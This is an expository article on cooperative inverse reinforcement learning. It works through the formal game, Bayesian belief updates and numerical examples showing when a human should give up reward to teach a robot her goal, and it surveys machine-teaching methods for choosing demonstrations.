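# What a Human Should Reveal About Their Goals in Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

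## The game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that does not

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, and the machine has to work out from the person's behaviour what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to pursue what people actually want. Later papers often call the model an assistance game. The "robot" can be any artificial agent.

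"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with the example of making coffee. A person who wants coffee and knows the kitchen makes it efficiently, but a robot that watches this one run learns rather little about how to get coffee on another day. To teach the robot, the person would do better to explain the steps, show where the backup supplies are, and point out what to do if the pot is left too long on the heating plate. The robot might ask about an unfamiliar button or try making a pot itself, even if the result is undrinkable. This takes longer than simply making a cup, but it may be worth the time if the robot will be making the coffee from now on.

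### The pieces of the game

The game is formally a tuple, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with a small task in which a human and a robot make office supplies, and the robot does not know how much the human values paperclips relative to staples.

| Piece | Meaning | In the office-supplies task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states the world can be in | the human's stock of paperclips and staples, and the round number |
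| Aᴴ | the human's actions | make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the new items join the stock and the round number goes up |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward both players receive, which depends on θ | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
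| P₀ | the starting distribution over states and θ | θ equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1: how much later rewards count | |

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀ and so agree on how likely each goal was at the start. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and see what the other chose. In the office task, they take turns, and the human goes first. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) has the human move first within every step, which lets the robot react at once. The robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes only past states and actions as input. The robot therefore gets no direct information about θ from the rewards earned during play.

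A pair of policies earns the expected discounted sum of rewards,

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

where the average runs over the possible goals as well as over chance events in the world. An optimal pair makes J as large as possible.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the definition mentions neither. The value of an action a to the human is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which depends on what the robot will do, and therefore on what the robot has concluded from a. An action that brings slightly less reward now can still be the better choice if it makes the robot more useful later. The robot's reward depends on a θ it cannot see, so a better estimate of θ raises the reward it can expect to earn. An older model of assistance, the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, treated the human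 as part of the robot's environment, so the human had no decision to make and therefore no reason to teach.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the original game with a variant that rewards both players directly for the accuracy of the robot's inference, which makes informing the robot the whole aim. In the original game, information is valuable only for the reward it later brings, so a human may sensibly leave the robot ignorant of things that would not change what it does.

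### Reading a goal off behaviour

The robot's side of the problem was studied earlier as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two faults in using IRL alone to align a robot. The first is that a robot that adopts the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward fixes this by making the human's reward the robot's objective. The second, deeper fault is that IRL assumes the human performs the task efficiently, which rules out making coffee slowly to teach the robot.

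Behaviour rarely settles on one reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a four-state example in which the same choices make sense if the reward lies in any one of three states. They concluded that the observer should keep a probability distribution over reward functions and not pick a single winner. In the cooperative game this distribution is the robot's belief, b(θ), and Bayes' rule revises it after each human action:

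new b(θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × old b(θ).

The rule needs a model of how likely each action is under each goal. The usual choice is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)).

Here Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and β sets how strongly the human prefers better actions. At β = 0 she acts at random. As β grows without limit, she takes only the best actions, choosing evenly among ties.

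A block-building task from Lazarski and Fisac gives a case small enough to compute. Two players are building one of two Tetris shapes, and one block already stands on another. If the human wants an L, the next block can equally well go on top or at the side. If she wants the other shape, only the side is right. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.25 in the other shape and 0.75 in the L, and give a right placement the value 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1, a human who wants the other shape places the block at the side with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73; one who wants the L does so with probability 0.5. After a block at the side, the belief in the other shape becomes

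(0.25 × 0.73) / (0.25 × 0.73 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

The same sum for other values of β, and for a block on top, gives these beliefs in the other shape:

| β the robot assumes | After a block at the side | After a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| no limit | 0.40 | 0 |

The two columns differ greatly. A block on top can rule out the other shape completely, since nobody who wanted that shape and acted well would put it there. A block at the side never raises the robot's belief in the other shape above 0.40, however rational the robot takes the human to be, because someone building an L would place a block there half the time. The robot therefore still thinks the L is more likely even after a human who wants the other shape has made the only correct move.

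### Best responses and regret

The arithmetic above treated the human's policy as fixed and derived what the robot should infer from her actions. In game theory, a best response to a fixed policy is the policy that achieves the highest J when paired with it. Suppose the human gives an expert demonstration, meaning that she maximises her own reward on her turn and ignores the effect on the robot's belief. If the robot must then act alone, its best response is to infer θ by IRL and act on what it has inferred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human's best response to such a robot is not always an expert demonstration.

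Two policies can also be best responses to each other and still make a poor pair. For example, if the human's actions earn no reward in themselves, and she acts at random while the robot ignores her, neither gains by changing policy alone. An optimal pair must earn at least as much expected reward as any other pair.

Regret measures the loss from the robot's ignorance as the reward it would have collected had it known the true θ, minus the reward it does collect.

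### Why only the belief matters

General problems in which several decision-makers each see different things are among the hardest that computer scientists study. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding an optimal pair of policies for the cooperative game is easier, even though each player might base its choices on everything that has happened so far. Their argument adds an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see in common, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". Such a rule is all the human needs, because θ is her only private information and never changes. This turns the two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker with a partly hidden state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each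 combination of world state and goal.

In a POMDP the decision-maker loses nothing by forgetting the history and keeping only a probability distribution over the hidden state. The world state is in plain view here, which leaves the distribution over θ. There is therefore an optimal pair in which the robot's choice depends only on the state s and its belief b, while the human's depends on s, b and the θ she knows:

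πᴿ(s, b) and πᴴ(s, b, θ).

What the human reveals can therefore affect later play only by changing the robot's belief b or the state of the world. Two demonstrations that lead to the same state and the same belief have the same value from then on, so the human can choose between them by the reward received during each demonstration. Repeating a hint has no value as information if it leaves b unchanged.

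What an action tells the robot depends on the coordinator's rule for choosing it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a kitchen in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If the rule is "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", the robot can infer the goal from one slice of bread, but if the rule is "bread in either case", it learns nothing from the same slice. The robot therefore has to know the whole rule before it can interpret the action. There are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| such rules, already 729 for three actions and six recipes, so solving the game takes special methods.

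Some later work leaves the robot's belief b out of the human's policy. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and let the human's policy depend only on s and θ. They do this for simplicity, but they also cite the 2016 paper as having shown that an optimal human policy of this form exists. The policy in the 2016 result, however, also depends on b. This matters for teaching, because a human who ignores b will give the same hint in the same state whether or not the robot has already learned from it.

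### What a robot does when the lessons are over

A second result concerns a robot that must act alone and will learn nothing more. It should behave as if the mean of its belief were the truth. Ramachandran and Amir proved the underlying fact for IRL. Fix a policy π, and let w count how often π is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The value of π under reward function R is then the weighted sum w · R, which is linear in R. Averaging over the belief gives

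E[w · R] = w · E[R],

so the policy with the highest expected value is the one that is best for the average reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues carry this over to the cooperative game and state it for the mean of θ. The mean of θ yields the average reward function when the reward is linear in θ, as it is for paperclips and staples.

Suppose that in the office task the human makes 2 staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 2 paperclips when it is above 2/3. After the robot sees 2 staples, its belief about θ is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with mean 1/6. Its three options have expected values of 90 × 5/6 = 75 for the staples, 50 for the even split and 90 × 1/6 = 15 for the paperclips, so it makes 90 staples. It would make the same choice for any mean below 4/9, so a human who strongly prefers staples does not need to convey how strong that preference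 is.

In the middle case, the human makes one of each, the robot's mean estimate of θ is 1/2, and the robot makes 50 of both for a reward of 50. If the true θ is 0.65, making 90 paperclips would have earned 58.5, so the regret is 8.5. A more informative signal would have helped here only if it raised the mean above 5/9, the point at which the robot switches to making 90 paperclips.

The result does not apply while the robot can still learn. A robot that expects to see more of the human's behaviour may do better to wait or ask, even when the current mean favours one action.

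### What the game takes for granted

The human knows θ from the start, but people often learn what they like by trying things. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* studies a human who learns this way.

She also cannot write θ down for the robot. If she could, the game would be trivial. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given driving as a task where it is hard to state exactly how to trade one aim off against another. Attempts to state a goal can go badly wrong even in much simpler settings. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Malik and colleagues assume that the human cannot tell the robot which meal she wants. This is a strong assumption for a choice between soup and a sandwich, though it would be more natural for driving.

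The strongest assumption is that each player knows how the other will behave. An optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ. The human can follow the robot's belief only because she knows its prior and how it updates. In the block example, a human who thinks the robot assumes β = 3 expects a block on top to lower its belief in the other shape to 0.03; if the robot assumes β = 1, the belief falls only to 0.15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players with one coordinated policy is infeasible in practice. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, add that people may find an ordinary, near-optimal demonstration easier to give than an optimal lesson, because the lesson requires them to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

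In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) remove the prior agreement. Their two players start without a common language and play T rounds, and the goal may change from round to round. They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between what the players earn and what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. As T grows, their algorithms achieve an average reward per round of at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of that benchmark. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their assistant sees the reward after every round, an advantage that the robot in the original game lacks. The guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm they designed, so it does not cover people who teach naturally.

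## Deciding when informing the robot is worth a loss of reward

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by hand, and its solution shows when a human should give up reward to inform the robot. The human makes one batch and then the robot makes one, with θ uniform from 0 to 1 as before. The two batches earn these rewards:

| Batch | Reward if the human makes it | Reward if the robot makes it |
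|---|---|---|
| staples only | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) |
| an even split | 1 | 50 |
| paperclips only | 2θ | 90θ |

### What the robot makes of an expert

An expert looks only at the middle column. She makes 2 staples when θ is below 0.5 and 2 paperclips when it is above. At 0.5 all three batches earn 1, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the expert break the tie by making one of each.

A robot that expects this behaviour infers from 2 staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Its expected reward is then 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 for making staples, 50 for an even split and 22.5 for paperclips. It therefore makes 90 staples, and by the same reasoning it makes 90 paperclips if the human makes 2 paperclips. If the human makes one of each, θ must be 0.5, so an even split earns 50 and either single item earns 45. The robot's best response is therefore to copy the human's choice on a larger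 scale.

The robot's replies stay the same without the tie at θ = 0.5, a value that has probability zero. If the robot instead assumes the human is noisily rational, an even split is as likely from a human slightly below 0.5 as from one equally far above, so its mean estimate is still 0.5. With β = 1, its mean estimate after 2 staples is about 0.35, which is low enough for it to make 90 staples. The robot learns too little from the staples only when β falls below about a third. It then makes 50 of each whatever the human does, so she would gain nothing by giving up reward to teach it.

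### The human's best response

A human who knows how the robot will reply can add up both batches before she chooses. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that writes the proof out, puts the choice as one between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips. These earn 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She is indifferent between the staples and the even split when

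92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 1 − 51/92 = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these two values she should make one of each, although an expert would do so only at 0.5.

When θ = 0.49, the expert makes 2 staples for a reward of 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, she earns 1.00 and the robot earns 50, for a total of 51. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she raises the total by 4.08.

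This proves the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on expert demonstrations. Write πᴱ for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to π. The theorem says that there are games of this kind, with a learning phase followed by a phase in which the robot acts alone, where

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

The inner br is the best response of a robot that infers θ from expert behaviour, and the outer br is the human's best response to that robot. In some games, the robot's assumption that the human acts as an expert gives the human a reason to act differently. One example is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that such games exist.

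The robot does not need to know that the human's rule has changed. At θ = 0.49, it wrongly concludes from the even split that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes the right batch. A robot that knew the new rule would conclude that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, which has the same mean of 0.5, so it would make the same batch. Its responses to the human's other two batches would not change either, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

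They are also the best pair available. The human and the robot each have three batches to choose from, so the robot has only 27 possible rules for replying to her. Checking the human's best response to each rule shows that copying her choice earns the most. Some other rules also give stable pairs, in which neither player gains by switching alone. For example, if the robot answers 2 paperclips with 90 staples and 2 staples with 90 paperclips, the human does best to make the item she wants less. This reversed code earns 68.28 on average, about 1 less than copying. If the robot uses the reversed code but the human acts as if it copies her, the average falls to 24.80. Hadfield-Menell warns that some games can even have two optimal pairs in which the robot interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways.

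Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from the theorem that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even at some loss of reward. The proof shows that such users have an incentive to do this, but experiments are needed to find out whether people respond to it.

### Cost and gain at each value of θ

For θ below 0.5, the human loses 2(1 − θ) − 1 = 1 − 2θ in reward on her own batch if she makes an even split. The split changes the robot's reward by 50 − 90(1 − θ) = 90θ − 40. She should make it only when this change is larger than her loss.

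| θ | Cost to the human's batch | Change in the robot's batch | Net effect of the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | −13.00 | −13.40 |
| 0.44 | 0.12 | −0.40 | −0.52 |
| 0.445 | 0.11 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | +4.10 | +4.08 |

When θ = 0.30, the human gains nothing by telling the robot more, because the robot would make 90 staples even if it knew θ exactly. Giving up reward to inform the robot can be worthwhile only when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, the values at which the robot's best choice changes.

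In the row for 0.445, the robot is about to make the wrong batch, but the human should let it go ahead because correcting it would gain 0.05 in reward and lose 0.11. This happens between 4/9 and 41/92, a gap of about 0.0012, so it is rare in this game, but it shows that the robot choosing wrongly is not by itself a sufficient reason to inform it.

### What teaching earns on average

The calculations below use the same game but average the rewards over θ and vary the size of the robot's batch. Neither the paper nor the thesis does either, and the results are unpublished.

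With an expert, the total is 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. That larger number averages 3/4, so expert play earns 69.00. A teaching human earns the same outside the middle band and 51 inside it. Her advantage rises in a straight line from 0 at 41/92 to 5 at the centre and falls back to 0 at 51/92. The area under this triangle is

½ × (10/92) × 5 = 25/92 ≈ 0.27,

which brings the average to 69.27.

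For comparison, suppose someone told the robot θ exactly, without any loss of reward to the human. She could then make whatever earned her most, for an average of 1.50, and the robot would average 67.78, for a total of 69.28. Teaching with three crude signals therefore recovers 90/92, or about 98 per cent, of the reward lost because the robot didn't know θ.

The human reveals very little to achieve this. An expert's choice between two equally likely batches carries one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The teaching human's choice among three batches carries about 1.39 bits. No finite number of bits would specify θ exactly, but the robot only needs to know which of its three possible actions is best. Humans with θ = 0.46 and θ = 0.54 want different things, but neither loses anything by sending the robot the same message as the other.

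The average gain from teaching depends heavily on how good the robot's compromise is. When the robot can make 50 of each item, the gain is 0.27 on 69, less than half of one per cent. If it could make 60 of each, the middle band would run from 31/92 to 61/92 and the average gain would be 225/92 ≈ 2.45, nine times as large. An expert's demonstration almost never leads the robot to choose the compromise, so the better the compromise, the more the human loses by demonstrating as an expert.

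### When the robot's later work matters more

Now multiply everything the robot makes by a factor s. An expert's demonstration still leads it to copy her choice, but the human's point of indifference moves:

(2 + 90s)(1 − θ) = 1 + 50s, so θ = (1 + 40s)/(2 + 90s).

At s = 0 the robot makes nothing, the threshold is 1/2, and the human behaves as an expert. As s grows, the threshold falls towards the robot's switching point of 4/9. The average gain from teaching is 25s²/(2 + 90s).

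| s | Lower threshold | Average gain from teaching | Share of the gain from telling the robot θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4828 | 0.0009 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.4545 | 0.023 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.4457 | 0.27 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.4446 | 2.77 | 99.8% |

The threshold barely changes once s exceeds 1. Beyond that point, making the robot more productive hardly changes which humans should teach, and mostly increases how much they gain from teaching. When s is small, the human's own batch is a large part of the total, so she reveals much less of her information because revealing it would lose too much reward.

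*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches demonstrations from people with different preferences and then maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person has a reason to exaggerate her preferences, since this pulls the robot's compromise her way. This is manipulation, whereas the human in the office game departs from expert behaviour to help both players. But the same trade-off applies, between reward from a person's own work and influence over the robot's. If her own work earns her enough compared with what the robot does afterwards, a misleading demonstration loses her more reward than it can gain. For rewards that are whole numbers up to M, Fickinger and colleagues prove that honest demonstration is best once a person weights her own work more than M times as heavily as the robot's. A lower weight also helps. In a vote with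 three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when the vote itself earns the voter reward with a weight of 1.

When rewards are not whole numbers, the bound also depends on the smallest gap between a person's best and next-best reward. The office game has no smallest gap, because θ can be arbitrarily close to 0.5. So a human whose θ is close enough to 0.5 should still make one of each, however little the robot produces. At θ = 0.49, giving up 0.02 of reward is worthwhile once s exceeds 0.02/4.1, or about 0.005.

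### Games where the trade disappears

In some games, the human can inform the robot without losing any reward, which Lazarski and Fisac call zero-cost pedagogy. In their block-building task, each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Both the top and the side are correct placements for the L, so a human who wants the L can always choose the top and leave the side to signal the other shape. If the robot understands this code, it learns the goal from one block, and the two players earn the full 2 points whichever shape she wants. In the office game, the human can choose between equally rewarding signals only at θ = 0.5. At every other value, one batch is strictly best for her own reward, so she loses some of it by choosing any other signal.

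An informative move can also be worthless because of how the robot interprets it. In the block task, suppose the robot assumes the human is an expert and starts out more than 2/3 confident that she wants the L. It will finish the L after either move, because even a block at the side cannot raise its belief in the other shape to one half. If she wants the other shape, no move will help, however much reward she is willing to give up, so the robot has to change how it interprets her moves.

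### Repetition, mistakes and effort

The office game ends after one batch each, but a longer game changes how much a lesson is worth. Suppose θ stays fixed and the robot makes the same batch every day for N days without seeing the human act again. One lesson then serves for all N batches, which is the same as setting s = N. If each day counts nine tenths as much as the day before, an endless run of days gives s = 10. A human who also acts every day can spread a message over several batches or correct a misunderstanding the next day, and in some games even waiting can serve as a signal.

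This advantage disappears when the human's preference changes from day to day, as in the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, because what the robot learned about θ yesterday is out of date. Every human action then has to both earn reward and inform the robot about that day's θ.

Larger games are also harder to solve. The search is easy here because the robot has only 27 rules and the human's best reply can be found separately for each θ. The number of robot rules grows exponentially with the number of human actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximate algorithm for larger demonstration tasks.

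The solution also assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If θ is 0.1 and she accidentally makes one of each, her own batch loses 0.8, but the robot treats the even split as deliberate and makes 50 of each, which loses another 31. She can also teach too much. If she made the even split for every θ from 36/92 to 56/92, a range twice as wide as the right one, the average reward would drop back to 69.00, the same as for an expert who never teaches. Small errors in the thresholds matter much less, because the two choices earn almost the same reward near them.

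Finally, working out what the robot will infer takes effort, which the game's reward doesn't account for. If that effort offset more than 0.27 of reward every time the human played, she would do better on average to act as an expert, unless she could tell immediately that θ was far from 0.5. Hadfield-Menell makes a similar point about a human who labels the best action in a series of situations. More careful labels teach the robot faster, but they take more attention and leave the human doing more of the work that the robot was supposed to take over.

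The robot could do some of this work itself. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from the observation that human teaching is routinely suboptimal, and has the robot ask people to choose between two courses of action where their demonstrations left the reward unclear. In the office game, a robot that had just seen an expert make 2 staples could ask whether she would prefer 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot would learn everything it needs to know from her answer. Across all values of θ, such questions would be worth 0.28 on average, slightly more than she could gain by teaching, provided that she loses almost no reward by answering.

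## Choosing a demonstration that separates the possible goals

In the office game, the human chose among three batches. Someone steering a robot through a building can choose among thousands of routes, and the robot learns something different from each. How much a route reveals about her goal depends on the options she passes up along the way.

### What one route rules out

Most work on this question assumes that reward is linear in features, so that R(s) = θ · φ(s). Here φ(s) lists measurable properties of a state, and θ holds the weight of each. Write μ(s, a) for the feature counts of an action, meaning the expected total of each feature, with later steps discounted, if the human takes a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The value of the action is then θ · μ(s, a). When an optimal human takes a and could have taken b, the robot can conclude that

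θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Geometrically, this is a straight cut through the origin of the space of possible weights, removing every θ for which b would have been better. A route gives one such cut for each option the human rejected at each step, though many of the cuts are redundant.

Brown and Niekum (2018) give an example in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that is small enough to work by hand. A grid has two rows of three cells. The top left cell ends the task, the top middle cell is grey, and the others are white. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The robot does not know the weight w of a white cell or the weight g of the grey one. Suppose the true values are w = −1 and g = −3, so the human wants to finish quickly but will take a short detour to avoid the grey cell.

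If she starts at the bottom left, she steps up and finishes. She could have waited a step at the price of one more white cell, so w cannot be positive. The robot learns nothing about g, and half of the plane remains. From the bottom middle, the white route is exactly as long as the route through the grey cell. She takes the white one, so g ≤ w. From the top right, she can take two steps through the grey cell or four steps round it. She goes round, so

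0.9w + 0.81w + 0.729w + 0.656w ≥ 0.9g + 0.81w, which gives g ≤ 2.539w.

The last column below assumes that each weight could at first lie anywhere from −5 to 5.

| Start of the demonstration | What the robot learns | Share of possible weights left |
|---|---|---|
| bottom left | w ≤ 0 | 50% |
| bottom middle | also g ≤ w | 12.5% |
| top right | also g ≤ 2.539w | 4.9% |

The route from the top right passes through both of the other starting cells, so it alone gives all three constraints on the weights. No further demonstration in this grid can narrow them, because the human's whole policy is optimal for exactly the weights that satisfy w ≤ 0 and g ≤ 2.539w. A robot that had seen only the route from the bottom middle might settle on g = −2. Starting from the top right, it would then go through the grey cell and earn −4.51 when it could have earned −4.10.

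Once one weight is fixed, an observer can use the same reasoning to infer the minimum sizes of other weights as well as their directions. In a delivery task from *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each action carries a penalty of 1, and the demonstrator takes ten actions to make a delivery, including two to go around some mud. An observer can infer that the delivery is worth at least 10 (its true value is 26) and that the penalty for entering the mud is at least 2 (its true value is 3).

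### Giving up reward along the route

In these examples the human always took an optimal route and only the starting point varied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix the starting point and let her take a worse route if the robot will learn more from it. Computing her exact best response takes too long for a realistic task, so they use an approximation for linear rewards.

It relies on the fact that two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same reward, whatever θ is. A robot that uses IRL and takes the human for an expert does best to reproduce the feature counts it saw in the demonstration. The human should therefore show it the counts that she wants it to reproduce. Her rule is to choose the route τ that maximises

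φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The vector φ(τ) holds the feature counts along the route, so φ(τ) · θ is the reward she earns during the demonstration. The vector φ_θ holds the average counts the robot would expect from a person whose reward parameter is θ. The second term is the squared distance between φ(τ) and φ_θ, and η sets how much reward she will give up to reduce it. When η = 0, the rule produces an expert demonstration.

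An invented example shows how the terms work together. The human has eight steps and starts on a square between two places, A and B, each one step away. The human earns 1 for each step at A, 0.9 for each step at B, and nothing for a step on the middle square. To keep the sum short, the example allows only the four routes in the table. The robot expects the human to choose among whole routes with noisy rationality, with β = 0.3, which makes φ_θ about 4.2 steps at A and 3.3 at B.

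| Route | Steps at A, at B | Reward | Squared distance | Score at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to A and stay | 8, 0 | 8.0 | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| go to B and stay | 0, 8 | 7.2 | 40.1 | 3.2 |
| visit A, then B | 4, 3 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| do not move | 0, 0 | 0 | 28.2 | −2.8 |

An expert goes to A and stays there. For any η above about 0.05, a human following the rule visits both places and earns 1.3 less reward. If the weights can lie between −1 and 1, the values that best explain eight steps at A are 1 for A and −1 for B, since a person who disliked B would be the least likely to go there. A robot that later started next to B, with no time to reach A, would avoid B and earn nothing, when it could have earned 7.2. If the human visits both places, the best-fitting values are 0.58 for A and 0.46 for B, which are too low but have the right signs and the right order.

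The quantity that the human really wants to reduce is the robot's regret. To compute it she would have to work out, for every candidate route, what the robot would infer, what it would then do, and what that would earn under the true θ. The distance needs only the feature counts. It is a reasonable substitute because a robot that reproduces φ(τ) where it should have produced φ_θ loses

θ · (φ_θ − φ(τ)) ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖,

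so a small distance guarantees a small loss. A large distance does not guarantee a large loss, because the distance also penalises mismatches in features that hardly affect the reward. The rule can therefore make the human give up reward to correct errors that would have done no harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task on a grid. Each feature was a smooth bump centred on a point that both players knew, and each weight came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. During the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started from a random cell and acted alone. It used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the human is noisily rational in choosing whole routes. The experiment compared the rule with expert demonstration on the same 500 sampled reward functions in each of two conditions,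 one with 3 features and one with 10. In the illustrated example, the expert heads for the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the maximum is. A human following the rule visits both areas of high reward.

Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the robot's regret, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the routes that the two reward functions would lead a noisy person to take. Every comparison gave an F statistic above 962, with p below 0.0001. F compares the difference between the two kinds of demonstration with the unexplained variation, so values this high make chance a very unlikely explanation but don't give the size of the improvement. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that fewer features are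 easier to teach. The experiment had no human participants. The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would learn, and the researchers tuned η in advance by cross-validation, so the result is evidence that the approximation works when its assumptions hold.

### How much noise the robot should expect

The same robot learns more or less from a good teacher depending on how rational it assumes her to be. In the example with A and B, compare a human for whom a step at B earns 0.9 with one for whom it earns only 0.2. These are the steps at A and at B that the robot would expect from each:

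| β the robot assumes | B earns 0.9 | B earns 0.2 | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 2.8 | 3.0, 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.2, 3.3 | 5.9, 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.9, 0.1 | 8.0, 0.0 | 0.2 |
| no limit | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 0 |

At β = 0, nothing the human does can change the robot's belief. With no limit on β, the robot expects a human with either reward to go to A and stay, so she cannot show which reward is hers. Different rewards produce clearly different expectations only between these extremes, and she can then aim to match the expectation for her own reward. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β in the navigation task, the robot's regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A designer who expects users to teach should therefore not program the robot to treat them as perfect, even if they make no mistakes.

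### Choosing where to start

Machine teaching is the study of how to pick the best training examples for a learner whose method the teacher knows. Unlike in the cooperative game, the learner's accuracy is the goal in itself. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, introduced machine teaching to IRL. Their teacher always follows an optimal route and chooses only where to begin.

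Their algorithm measures the robot's uncertainty by the volume of weight vectors that are still possible. It estimates this volume by drawing many weight vectors at random from a box and counting those that remain after all the cuts so far. It then picks the starting state whose route would remove the most, and repeats this until little volume is left. In the six-cell grid, it would start at the top right, which removes 95 per cent of the possible weights. The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning further ahead. Because a cut never removes more volume when it comes later, a greedy choice of k demonstrations removes at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the volume that the best k could remove.

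Cakmak and Lopes tested this on two maps. On the first, the robot had to reach a single target over two kinds of ground, and the algorithm needed only one demonstration. It started where a short route over high-penalty ground and a long route over low-penalty ground were almost equally good. The second map had two targets, and the demonstrations started near points where both were about equally attractive. The algorithm needed more than one demonstration there, because a single route to one target could also mean that the human wanted to avoid the other. With random starting points, the robot needed on average 16 times as many demonstrations to perform about as well on the first map, and 8 times as many on the second. People seldom find such informative starting points without advice.

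Close decisions are informative because they leave little room for other explanations, but this assumes that the human decides correctly. Suppose that in the six-cell grid g were −2.6, just beyond the threshold of −2.539. The detour from the top right would then beat the grey cell by only 0.05, and a noisily rational human with β = 1 would choose it with a probability of 0.51. At g = −3 the probability is 0.60. A robot that assumes perfect choices would draw the same conclusion from a given choice in either case, and if the human chose wrongly, it would permanently rule out the true weights. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which robots teach people, similarly warns that examples that straddle a decision boundary may also be the hardest for a human learner to interpret. It proposes starting with easier examples, but user studies found no strong effect.

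### The smallest set that is enough

A small remaining volume does not guarantee good behaviour, since the robot may still pick a bad θ from it. Brown and Niekum also point out that if the human demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the two cuts keep opposite sides of the same surface, so only the surface itself remains. With three or more features, many different rewards may lie on that surface, but it has no volume, so the algorithm measures zero uncertainty and stops.

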